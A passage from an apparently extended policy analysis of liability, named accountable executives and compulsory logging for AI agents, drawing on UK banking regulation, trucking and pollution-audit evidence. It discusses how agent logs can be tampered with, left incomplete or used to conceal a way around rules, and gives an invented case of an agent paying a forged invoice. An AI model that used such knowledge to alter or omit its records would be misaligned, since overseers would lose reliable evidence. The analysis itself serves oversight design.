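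So personal exposure probably has to involve something an employer cannot reimburse, such as prison, a ban from the profession or public disgrace. Jennifer Arlen supports prosecuting responsible officers, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*. *Battle for our Souls* (2023) argues from psychology that law also deters by expressing condemnation, and that this requires individual as well as corporate liability. If so, naming a person could have an effect well beyond that of the expected fine. Whether naming people changes what firms do is still an empirical question.

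### The firm that would rather not look

The argument about records has a weakness that Arlen identified and named in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), and later set out with numbers in an article with Reinier Kraakman. A company that monitors itself deters some wrongdoing, which lowers its liability, but it also uncovers wrongdoing that happens anyway, which raises its liability. If the second effect is larger, the company is better off not monitoring.

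In their example, five employees break the rules if the company does not monitor them, and the authorities detect one violation in five. With monitoring, only three break the rules, but the authorities detect half of the violations. If the penalty for each detected violation is *F*, the company expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × *F* = *F* without monitoring and 3 × 1/2 × *F* = 1.5*F* with it, plus the cost of monitoring. Raising the penalty gives the company even more reason not to monitor, because the extra liability grows with *F*.

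Arlen and Kraakman mention a real example of this risk. The US government built a case against Princeton Newport, a trading firm, using the firm's own trading records and taped telephone calls. Logging rules require AI providers to create the same kind of record.

Their article is mainly about deliberate wrongdoing by employees, though they hold that the basic analysis also applies, with modifications, to accidents. The objection may be even stronger for AI systems. A broker who knows that his firm tapes his calls has a reason to behave, but a provider can't count on recording to give an AI agent a similar reason. Logs reduce harm mainly when engineers read them and fix the problems they find. A provider that keeps logs but ignores them takes on the extra liability without gaining the protection.

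The invented example has the same problem, because it assumed that the provider had logs. Suppose instead that the provider can choose whether to keep logs, which cost nothing and, as before, raise the share of harms it pays for from 25 to 60 percent. The amounts below are in millions of euros a year. The last column shows the result if a court presumes that a provider without logs caused the harm, so that it pays for 80 percent of harms.

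| Provider's choice | Expected harm to others | Provider's cost under ordinary liability | Provider's cost if missing logs count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No logs, no safeguard | 10 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| No logs, safeguard | 4 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Logs, no safeguard | 10 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Logs and safeguard | 4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Logs make the safeguard worth buying, but under ordinary liability a provider's cheapest choice is to keep no logs and buy no safeguard. Once missing logs count against the provider, the cheapest choice is to keep logs and buy the safeguard. Such a rule is called a *rebuttable presumption*, meaning that a court takes a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it. To have this effect, the rule must make a provider without logs pay more often than a provider with them, which in this example means paying for more than 60 percent of harms.

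A fine for missing logs can have the same effect, but the expected fine must exceed €1.9 million a year, the difference between €4.4 million and €2.5 million. The AI Act's maximum fine for a mid-sized provider is €15 million, so the provider would have to believe it faced about a 13 percent chance of the maximum fine each year. That probability seems high, given that the authorities have yet to inspect anyone.

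The other reply is to reward firms that look for their own violations. Arlen and Kraakman favour making liability depend partly on whether the company monitored itself, investigated and reported what it found. In their example, the penalty is twice the cost of proper monitoring and a company that monitors properly owes nothing, so monitoring costs the company half as much as not monitoring. American authorities adopted policies of this kind in the 1990s. The federal sentencing guidelines of 1991 reduced penalties for companies that had met certain compliance duties, and the Environmental Protection Agency and the Justice Department's antitrust division announced that they would generally not bring criminal charges against firms that took proper steps to deter, report and correct violations. The voluntary-disclosure clause in the AI Kill Switch Act follows the same idea.

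Rewards are easy to get wrong. If the provider in the example received an 80 percent discount on its liability merely for keeping logs, it would keep them but skip the safeguard, because it would pay €1.2 million a year without the safeguard and about €2.5 million with it. Some American states went further with a different approach, making companies' environmental audits privileged, which restricts their use as evidence. This removes companies' reason to avoid looking for problems, but it would be a poor model for AI logs, because their value to the defence is as evidence.

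Arlen and Kraakman judged both the sentencing guidelines and the audit privileges inadequate. They preferred a high penalty that is reduced, but not to zero, for companies that fulfil all their policing duties. The reduced penalty should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that the company bears the full cost on average. In the invented example, a provider with logs would owe €167 million for a harm traced to it, and a provider without logs would have to owe more than €400 million. Most firms couldn't pay such sums, so the rule can't work for them.

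### Firms too poor to deter

A party that cannot pay its full liability is *judgment-proof*. Shavell points out that someone with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. He also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

A provider with €10 million in assets would save at most €0.6 million a year by buying the €2 million safeguard, even if victims traced every harm to it. If they traced only 60 percent of harms, the provider would need about €56 million in assets for the purchase to make sense. Neither better logs nor a larger fine can change this for the €10 million provider. Since many firms that build products on other companies' models are small, this limits the defence quite severely.

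Shavell discusses several remedies, including a legal requirement to carry liability insurance, so that the provider pays for expected harm through its premiums. This works well if the insurer can see how careful the firm is and price accordingly. If it can't, a fully insured firm has no reason to take care, and may behave worse than an uninsured one with its own assets at risk. In his examples, an insurer can cheaply verify that a firm has installed a safety device, but may not be able to tell how well it trains its staff. An insurer of AI agents could likewise verify that deletions take effect only after 48 hours, but would struggle to judge whether an overseer pays attention. Logs might help it do so, which would make them useful even without a lawsuit.

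A minimum level of assets would keep the poorest firms out of risky business. It would also keep out some firms that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case, a drawback Shavell (2005) stresses in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money to lose, but imprisonment is expensive for society.

The law can also extend liability to a richer party that has some control over the injurer. For AI, this could mean the large laboratory whose model a start-up rents, because the laboratory has assets at stake and can change the model or set conditions for access. Article 25 of the AI Act mostly does the opposite by moving the provider's duties from the laboratory to the start-up.

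That leaves direct regulation, which requires the safeguard as a condition of doing business. It reaches poor firms because they must comply before they cause any harm, but it is limited by what the regulator knows about good safeguards. For small providers, a stop function that an inspector can check is therefore likely to matter more than records that a court might later read.

### Other conditions under which deterrence fails

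Poverty and deliberate ignorance aside, deterrence breaks down in several more situations.

- Nobody brings the provider to court. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call this the disappearing defendant problem and separate it from the judgment-proof problem. The two need different cures. Logs help to find the defendant but do not make it any richer.
- The liability ends up with someone who can neither change the system nor pay the provider to change it. An overseer is the obvious case.
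- The provider cannot tell what the law expects. Arlen and Kraakman warn that uncertainty about the standard distorts conduct even if courts are right on average. They also think that courts judge equipment, such as tape recorders, more reliably than human effort. A provider might therefore spend on logging software and neglect the people who are supposed to read the logs.
- Nobody does the calculation. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) lists the assumptions of the classical theory, among them that people are narrowly self-interested and weigh all expected costs and benefits before they choose. A provider of a new kind of agent may have no idea whether its yearly chance of a disaster is 10 percent or 0.1 percent. If it guesses low, even full liability will not make it buy the safeguard.
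- The safeguard costs the provider more than it costs society. If it delays a launch and €5 million in profit goes to a rival in the meantime, the provider's total cost is €7 million, more than the €6 million in harm that it would prevent. The provider refuses even if it would have to pay for every harm, although society may lose little when customers simply buy from someone else.

A provider that installs a safeguard loses less business to its rivals if they have to install it too. A requirement that binds every provider can therefore get them to install it even when the threat of damages against each one does not, as long as someone enforces the requirement against all of them.

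## Does naming a responsible person change what firms do?

Rules that name a responsible person aim to put some of a company's legal risk on the manager who makes the decisions. The firm assigns each important function to one named person, because people who share a responsibility can each say that somebody else was handling it. It also writes down that person's duties, so that they can't plead ignorance later. Any sanction must then fall on that person in a way that the firm can't fully absorb.

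The effect depends heavily on who is named. A chief information officer can hire testers, postpone a launch or drop a supplier, but an overseer who watches an agent's alerts on a night shift cannot. Fear of blame may lead the officer to pay for a safer system, but it can only make the overseer more attentive, or so nervous that she halts everything.

### Britain's senior managers

The largest trial of naming a responsible person is in British finance. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped accountability by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. "A buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere," it wrote. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since March 2016 and most other financial firms since December 2019. Two regulators run it. The Prudential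 Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and markets.

The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes a regime in which a regulator must approve people before they take on a senior role, such as chief executive or chair of the audit committee. Each senior manager has a Statement of Responsibilities, and the firm draws up a map of who is responsible for what. Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to keep their part of the business under control, so a failure that happens despite such steps is not a breach. Firms must also certify every year that less senior staff in risky roles are fit for the job.

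Several sanctions fall on the individual. Banks can withhold deferred bonuses or claw back bonuses already paid, and the FCA's rules forbid a firm to pay an employee's regulatory fine. New employers must also obtain references covering the previous six years. Firms told the PRA they were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment, so a bad reference may worry managers more than a fine.

The PRA relies on supervision more than on punishment. Sam Woods, its head, said in 2018 that supervisors would ask which senior manager was "on the hook" for each priority. The PRA's evaluation includes several kinds of evidence on whether this works.

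| Evidence | Who reported it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Has the regime improved behaviour in the industry? | 117 senior managers | 94% said yes |
| The same question | 119 firms | 96% said yes |
| Has it helped to hold individuals to account? | PRA supervisors | About 70% said yes |
| Do senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong? | Bank employees, in an outside survey | 58% agreed in 2016, 66% in 2019 |
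| Events that led firms to cut someone's bonus | Firms | Nearly 400 from 2014 to 2018 |
| Disciplinary action against senior managers for breaking conduct rules | Firms | 16 notifications in about four and a half years |
| Investigations of individuals | PRA | 26 opened since January 2016 |

The two highest figures are opinions that regulated people gave to their own regulator, the PRA, which advises caution about them. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered less than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 firms concerned. The sample size seems a smaller problem than candour. A survey of 119 well-chosen firms would be enough if they answered honestly, but managers have little reason to tell the PRA that its main reform changed nothing.

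The employee survey is more persuasive because staff were judging their bosses and an outside body, the Banking Standards Board, asked the questions. But the regime was already starting in 2016, the survey covered a wider mix of employees over time, and there was no comparison with firms outside the regime.

The evidence of what firms did, from bonus cuts and notifications, is less encouraging. Rules on bonuses are older than the regime, and the PRA could not show that the regime had led to more or larger cuts. There were only sixteen notifications for roughly 7,850 senior posts, either because managers behave well or because firms don't report bad behaviour. The PRA called the number modest and wanted to remind firms of the reporting rules, which suggests it suspected under-reporting.

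The FCA has also taken little enforcement action. Money Age's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020) reports that the FCA opened 34 investigations under the regime between March 2016 and September 2020, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine. By then the regime covered almost 50,000 firms. The pace picked up for a while. The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. The law firm Ashurst counts 11 that the FCA opened in 2023, and seven in a later batch of 45 cases against individuals. With so few cases, the expected formal penalty is tiny. If the regime changes conduct, it probably does so through approvals, references and supervisors' questions.

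### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

The case of Carlos Abarca shows in detail what a named person and a paper trail can do. He was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, when it moved its systems to a new computer platform over a weekend in April 2018. Its branches, telephone lines and online banking began to fail almost immediately. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), the disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took at least eight months to resolve.

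Abarca's Statement of Responsibilities covered the design and management of the migration. He also answered for TSB's dealings with SABIS, a sister company that was building the platform. About two weeks before the move, SABIS sent a letter saying it was confident that the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the assurances from SABIS's own subcontractors came with caveats. In a memorandum recommending that the bank go ahead, Abarca attested that he was satisfied with the letter. He did not attach the letter or check whether SABIS had examined its subcontractors' assurances. The PRA concluded that he had not taken reasonable steps to supervise the supplier, though it did not find that he had acted deliberately, recklessly or dishonestly.

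Abarca had the power and the time to intervene, and he had been instrumental in postponing the same migration a few months earlier. But he lacked reliable information about the supplier's readiness, and being named as the responsible person did not lead him to ask for it.

The PRA set the fine for TSB's former information head at 15 percent of his annual income of £777,357, or £116,600, and took off 30 percent because he settled early. That left £81,620, about a tenth of a year's income, five years after the failure. The PRA can raise a fine it thinks is too small to deter, but it decided this was unnecessary. TSB itself was fined £48.65 million and paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings* (2023). Together, the bank's fines and redress came to about a thousand times his fine.

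The public notice is probably worse than the fine for anyone who wants another senior post. The case shows that written statements of responsibility let a regulator trace a fault to one person in a project that involved several companies, but it can't show how many failures such statements have prevented elsewhere.

### Which parts survive the reforms

The British government now wants to halve the regime's burden. Its *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) concludes from ten years' experience that several of the statutory requirements "don't deliver additional improvements in governance or conduct". The government consulted in 2025, and the regulators made modest changes between April and July 2026. A bill now before Parliament would remove annual certification and the detailed provisions on Statements of Responsibilities from the statute.

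On 22 October 2026 the regulators proposed to go further by abolishing the certification regime and letting firms notify them of some senior appointments instead of waiting for approval. The FCA would also stop requiring firms to submit updated Statements of Responsibilities, according to Lewis Silkin's *SM&CR Overhaul Gathers Pace* (2026). The National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) reports an estimated saving to firms of about £2 billion over ten years. New rules could follow in the second half of 2027.

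The regulators propose to keep named senior managers and their personal duties but drop much of the paperwork around them. Several firms had told the government that the annual certificate was a formality, though most of the responses came from firms and their trade associations, which have an interest in less paperwork. The regulators accept that a lighter regime may bring more risk, according to the National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms* (2026). Still, ten years of practice suggest that documents about responsibility quickly lose their value when nobody uses them, and the AI Act's many written procedures could have the same problem.

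### Chief executives who vouch for the accounts

The United States has made executives certify information that outsiders can partly check. In June 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of the largest listed companies to swear to their recent accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made certification permanent a month later. Chief executives and finance chiefs must certify each report and the controls behind it, and face up to 20 years in prison if they wilfully certify a false report. A later rule requires chief executives of brokers to similarly certify their controls on automated trading.

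If investors thought that a signature made accounts more reliable, share prices should have risen when executives signed. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, 2007) found no such reaction to the 2002 order requiring executives to certify their accounts, and suggested that investors could already tell good accounts from bad. Chang, Chen and colleagues (*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, 2006) found that, under the same order, the shares of certifying firms did gain. The gap between buying and selling prices also narrowed, a sign that traders worried less about others knowing more than they did. Hirtle (2006) found gains for bank holding companies, whose accounts are hard for outsiders to judge. These results may differ because a signature helps most where outsiders know least, which would favour certificates from AI providers.

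All three studies measured the behaviour of investors. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) looked at companies instead. They found that after the Act companies manipulated their accounting estimates less, but did more to inflate their profits through real business decisions, such as cutting discretionary spending. These changes can't all be attributed to making executives certify the accounts, because the Act changed much else and the scandals themselves may have frightened executives. The pattern is still worrying, because an AI executive who has to certify that a stop function works might move money to it from testing that nobody certifies.

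### Guilty because they could have prevented it

American food and drug law goes further. Under the *responsible corporate officer doctrine*, a court can convict an executive who neither took part in a violation nor knew about it. Prosecutors must show that the executive's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that the executive failed to do so. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and refined it in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park, president of the national food chain Acme Markets, was charged over rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. He argued that he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates, but the Court upheld his conviction and $250 fine.

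Penalties can be much heavier. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, a father and son who ran an Iowa company whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak. Prosecutors had found no evidence that either man knew the eggs were contaminated.

This rule comes close to what the case for intervention rights needs, because it bases liability on the authority to stop a harm. It also protects overseers, since an officer who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence. By the same logic, an overseer who had nine seconds to act would not be liable, but the executive who approved the agent's permissions months earlier would be.

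There is little evidence on whether the responsible corporate officer doctrine makes food safer. Prosecutors rarely use it, and it is hard to tell whether a company keeps its warehouse clean because its president fears prison or because he fears losing customers. Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 creates an offence of this kind.

### Do accountable overseers make fewer mistakes?

Researchers have tested whether overseers check a machine more carefully when they will have to answer for the result. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students carry out a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Compared with students who were not held accountable in these ways, those who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the aid had failed to flag, and less often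 followed the aid when better information contradicted it.

The experiment counted actual errors, so it is stronger evidence than a survey. But the students could check the aid against other information before they acted, and they answered to an experimenter, with no job or career at risk. The result probably applies to a radiologist who has time to look at a scan again, but it is weak evidence about oversight of an agent that acts at machine speed.

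*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how much responsibility people feel when a machine narrows their choices. The 274 participants watched videos of a delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations. A simulated AI left them six, four, two or one of six possible actions. Each time, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject every option. In the last round every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

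People with a single option reported feeling less responsible than the others, while those with two reported feeling about as responsible as those with six. In the rounds before the inevitable crash, people with one option also made the most accurate decisions, which is unsurprising because the AI had always left the right action available. Feeling responsible is therefore a poor measure of how well oversight works, at least when the machine is reliable.

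When participants had no real choice, they felt less responsible but did not blame the developer more, even though the developer could have changed the system. Their ratings don't show where a court would place liability, but they suggest that a provider can't rely on overseers to send it complaints. Nobody in the experiment was held accountable, so the result doesn't contradict the finding of Skitka and colleagues.

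### Whom would an AI company name?

British banks that use AI already have named people who answer for it. *The Mills Review* (Mills, July 2026) examined AI in retail finance for the FCA. According to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), the review found that the senior managers regime still works where AI assists people or works alongside them, and no respondent asked for a different model of accountability.

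When AI acts on its own within set boundaries and people only monitor it, Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) explains, it is still fairly clear who is accountable, but it is hard for that person to show meaningful control and therefore to prove that they took reasonable steps. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October 2026, but BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) thinks they do little to clarify what it expects.

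The named person in these cases works for the bank, which is the deployer. Much as Abarca did with SABIS, a manager who buys an AI agent has to decide whether to trust a supplier's assurance about a system that someone else built. The manager can refuse to buy, and if enough banks did so, providers would lose sales. But the regime doesn't make anyone at the AI laboratory answer for the assurance.

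To put the same pressure on a provider, a law would have to name the executive who decides on a model's release and default permissions. It would also need a regulator that knows these executives, questions them regularly and can keep them out of the job, which is where the British regime gets most of its force. The AI Act gives the AI Office no power to approve a provider's executives. The EU code of practice leaves responsibility to roles and committees, even though the parliamentary commission said bankers had hidden behind collective decisions.

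## Do compulsory logs change conduct or only record it?

Nobody can hold an executive to account for an AI agent's permissions without a record of what those permissions were. The case against TSB's chief information officer rested partly on a letter and a memorandum written at the time. An agent leaves no such record unless someone builds it to keep a log. A law that requires logs may help courts reconstruct events, and it may also make firms behave better because they know the record exists. The defence of intervention rights depends on the second effect, which is much harder to prove.

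### What a log has to hold

To connect a harm to a responsible party, a log has to identify the agent and whoever set it to work. It also has to record the instruction, the permission and who granted it, the action in detail, the time, the system version, any human intervention, and whether anyone could still undo the action at that moment.

Recent proposals for agent logs overlap heavily with this list. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes that each record link the original request to the scope of the permission, the relevant policy, the data touched and any escalation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds the chain of delegation as it stood when the agent acted, since permissions can change afterwards.

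It is easy to forget to record whether a decision could still be reversed. Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Phiri thinks many organisations could show six months later that the override happened, but far fewer could show what the clinician saw or whether intervention was possible then. A commenter points out that these facts exist only at the moment of the decision, so later paperwork cannot recover them.

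### How one missing field breaks the chain

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay its invoices. A fraudster emails a forged invoice in a real supplier's name with a different account number, and the wholesaler loses €42,000. The invented log below covers the 28 minutes in which this happened.

| Time | Who acted | Action | Instruction and authority | Could anyone still undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
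| 14:02:10 | Payments agent, release 4.2 | Changed the supplier's account number to the one in the email | Told by the purchasing team to pay this week's invoices; permission to edit supplier records on by default in release 4.2 | Yes |
| 14:02:14 | Payments agent, release 4.2 | Paid €42,000 to the new account | Same instruction; permission to pay up to €50,000 granted by the finance director | Yes, until 14:30 |
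| 14:09:00 | Overseer | Stopped the agent | Written authority to stop the agent, but not to recall payments | Yes, until 14:30 |
| 14:30:00 | Bank | Completed the payment | – | No |

An investigator can trace the loss from this log. The overseer stopped the agent within seven minutes, which was all she had authority to do. The payment could still have been recalled for another 21 minutes, but the wholesaler had never given her the power to recall payments. The provider had shipped release 4.2 with permission to edit supplier records switched on, so an email was enough to redirect the money.

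Each gap in the log would change who takes the blame.

- Without the account numbers, the log shows an ordinary payment to a known supplier.
- Without the source of the permission, the provider can claim that the wholesaler switched it on.
- Without the version, the wholesaler can't show that the permission came with an update, and engineers can't rerun the same system to find the fault.
- Without the last column, the overseer may appear to have stopped the agent too late, or to have had the chance to save the money and ignored it. She is also the only person whose own act the log records.

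The first gap is realistic. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) finds that the seven fields a draft internet standard requires in agents' audit records include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. A separate security guide from the software group OWASP recommends recording those details.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) make this point formally in *Auditable Agents*. An auditor who applies a rule to a log can reach one of three results: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the log has too little information to tell. If the wholesaler requires a person to approve any payment to a newly changed account, but the log has no field for approvals, every such payment gets the third result, however many events the log contains. They admit that this is not a deep result, but it means that whoever chooses the fields of a log also chooses which rules anyone can enforce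 from it.

They also want logs to include failed attempts. In their example, a policy check blocks the first version of an agent's email, a person approves the second, and the agent sends it with customer data included. If the log held only the sent email, an auditor couldn't tell whether it was routine or a way around the rule. When several agents work together, the log may identify the agent that acted but not the one that gave it the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns responsibility for keeping such records coherent across organisations to whoever runs the layer that coordinates the agents.

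### Why the agent's word is not enough

An agent can also produce an account of its reasons. The Singapore Consensus calls for developers to log these accounts, including the plans an agent rejected and the influence of information it retrieved. Engineers may find the logs useful. In the invented case, the logs might lead them to examine the forged email.

An agent's own account is weak evidence of why it acted. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) argues that the outward signs people use to infer a human's intentions are not reliable evidence of intentions in an agent. The paper takes no position on whether agents have an inner life. Its argument is conceptual, with no experiment behind it, and it notes that people also misreport the causes of their own behaviour. But an agent's explanation is another output of the system under investigation.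 If the explanation is that the supplier had changed banks, an investigator still has to check this against the email and with the supplier.

An agent that writes its own log raises a similar problem, because it may leave things out, and so does a provider that stores the only copy. Nian and colleagues rank four levels of protection from weakest to strongest: logs that anyone can alter without trace, logs that only allow additions, chained logs, and signed logs. In a chained log, each entry carries a code calculated from the one before, so a changed entry no longer matches what follows. A digital signature lets an outsider verify the record without relying on the original system.

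Even so, a firm that holds both the whole log and the signing keys could rewrite an entry and recalculate the rest. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* therefore recommends that another party hold the keys and a checkpoint, a fixed reference for testing the log. It also treats completeness as a separate problem from tampering. Leaving an event out of the log does not break the chain, so an auditor has to compare the log in both directions with a record that the agent does not write, which for the wholesaler would be the bank statement.

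Keeping such logs takes little computing time. Nian and colleagues report a tool that checks each action before it happens and writes a signed, chained record. It adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. The tool was more reliable at recording which agent acted than at recording the chain of instructions behind the action. Rebuilding a record afterwards works far less well. In another of their tests, once the researchers had removed every agent's identifiers, hidden statistical marks in the agents' text identified the right agent only 21 to 24 percent of the time.

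### Cameras, trucks and factories

Good logs would make it easier to attribute harm. Any evidence that people act differently when a law makes them keep records has to come from outside AI.

*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) is the cleanest test of recording against no recording. In Washington, DC, 1,189 of 2,224 police officers were randomly assigned cameras and followed for at least seven months. Officers mostly kept to their assignment, as those with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each and the others about 14. But the estimated effect on the use of force was an increase of 74 incidents per 1,000 officers a year, with a standard error of 87, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate fall to a larger rise. Civilian complaints did not change significantly either.

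An earlier experiment in Rialto, California, had raised high hopes. According to Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations*, shifts with cameras had half as many incidents of force as shifts without them, and complaints fell 90 percent from the year before. However, only 54 officers took part, and a comparison with the previous year can't separate the effect of the cameras from the effect of anything else that changed.

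The Washington result has limits too. Officers with and without cameras answered about a third of calls together, which could hide an effect if one camera restrains everyone present. Yokum and colleagues looked for this spillover and found no change in either group after the cameras arrived. They also considered whether bystanders' phones were already restraining officers, but found no effect from body cameras at night, when fewer other cameras are around. Their figures on force come from officers' own reports, so they would not show a fall in unreported force.

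American truck drivers changed their conduct when electronic logs became compulsory. Federal rules have limited their working hours since 1937, and drivers used to record those hours in paper logbooks they could falsify. From 18 December 2017, nearly all trucks had to carry an electronic logging device, which is much harder to manipulate. The Department of Transportation expected the devices to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

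Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2019), in *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, compared small trucking carriers with large ones that had installed the devices years before. The later published version used data from four million roadside inspections, with eight large carriers as the control group, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. Among carriers with a single truck, violations of the hours rules fell by 43 percent, but violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26 percent. Crashes among small carriers did not fall and may have risen.

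The likely reason is that most of these drivers are paid by how much they deliver and the devices measured only hours, so a driver who can no longer work extra hours has a reason to drive faster. Levinson notes in *'Data Driven' Review* that truckers, their employers and their customers have always found ways round the limits when those limits cost them money.

Enforcement also mattered. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, in MHL News, reports that inspectors found intentional hours violations in 10.6 percent of checks on independent drivers before the mandate, 8.0 percent during light enforcement, and 6.0 percent once penalties increased. The rate then levelled off, probably because roadside inspections are rare. The devices were not randomly assigned, and the large carriers may differ from one-truck businesses in other ways. The data also end less than nine months after the mandate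 began. Balthrop has said that hurried driving likely caused more accidents, but it is safer to conclude only that accidents did not fall.

The third case concerns records that were already compulsory but often false. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and send a yearly report to the regulator. Dishonest auditors could in theory lose their certification, but the factory chose and paid its auditor, and an audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29 percent of audits under this system falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it.

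Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. For a random half, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a flat fee from a central pool, and had an independent agency repeat a random 20 percent of their readings. In the second year they also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent. Auditors who worked for both groups at once reported more honestly on the plants under the new system. Pollution in those plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones.

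The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show which had the largest effect. They also caution that the result may not apply to other industries or countries.

### Why only Gujarat saw the harm fall

In Gujarat both groups of factories had to file audits, and pollution fell when the audits were made believable to a regulator that already punished the worst offenders. The trucking mandate likewise replaced a record that drivers could fake with one they mostly couldn't. The conduct it recorded improved, and it improved more when penalties rose. The Washington experiment varied who wore a camera, but not whether a supervisor watched the footage or what happened to an officer whom the footage showed breaking the rules.

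Gujarat's auditors also measured the harm itself, while the truck devices measured a stand-in for it. An AI log could do either. A log that records deletions and payments, and whether anyone could reverse them, comes close to measuring the harm. If inspectors only check that a person approved each sensitive action, a provider can satisfy them by having people approve actions more quickly, much as drivers made up lost hours by speeding.

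In these cases, the cameras and devices recorded the officers and drivers whose behaviour the authorities wanted to change, whereas an AI agent's log mainly records the agent and its overseer. The provider appears in the log only through the version number and the default permissions, so those two fields are the most likely to influence the provider's conduct. Yet the AI Act leaves the provider to design the log.

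A rule closer to the Gujarat experiment would have an outside auditor, whom the provider neither chooses nor pays, compare a sample of the agent's actions with records at banks, websites or cloud hosts. Nobody has tried this with AI providers, so the case for it rests on one trial in a very different industry.

### What today's agents record and disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines 30 widely used agents, drawing on public information up to 31 December 2025 and corrections from the developers.

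| What the public information shows | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed traces of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning without detailed traces | 6 |
| No monitoring of usage, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| No published results of internal safety tests | 25 |
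| No information on testing by third parties | 23 |

Twice as many AI agents have a documented stop control as give users a detailed trace of the agent's actions. This counts somewhat against the claim that a right to intervene also leads to record-keeping, although no law required these firms to offer both.

Even the ten agents with detailed traces may not keep logs reliable enough to use as evidence in a dispute. The trace on a user's screen may be incomplete, and the user may be unable to find out how long the provider keeps it or who can alter it.

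Websites also have trouble identifying agents. Only seven of the 30 agents publish stable technical identifiers that let a website recognise them, and six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. The best way to check that an agent's log is complete is to compare it with the logs of the websites it visited, but this doesn't work if a website can't tell the agent from a human visitor.

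The Index is limited because its researchers tested nothing themselves. Where they found no information, a firm may still keep excellent logs for its business customers. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 offered substantive comments. The researchers found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries. These gaps don't prove neglect, but they leave customers unable to reward the careful firms.

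Other evidence from 2026 is thinner. Nian and colleagues compared research tools and frameworks for evaluating, controlling and auditing AI systems, and found that only two offered records that reveal tampering. They also cite a scan that found 617 security problems in six open-source agent projects, and infer that projects this insecure are unlikely to produce trustworthy logs. The inference seems reasonable, but the scan did not examine logs.

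*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists ways logging can fall short of the AI Act. Logs may omit required events or the operator's identity, lack a link to the system version, cover only a sample, or be kept for less than the six-month minimum. The paper's software finds these gaps by reading companies' answers to compliance questionnaires, so it can catch a firm that admits to keeping logs for three months but not one that falsely claims six. The Gujarat auditors used to file false reports of this kind.

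### Too much to read, too much to reveal

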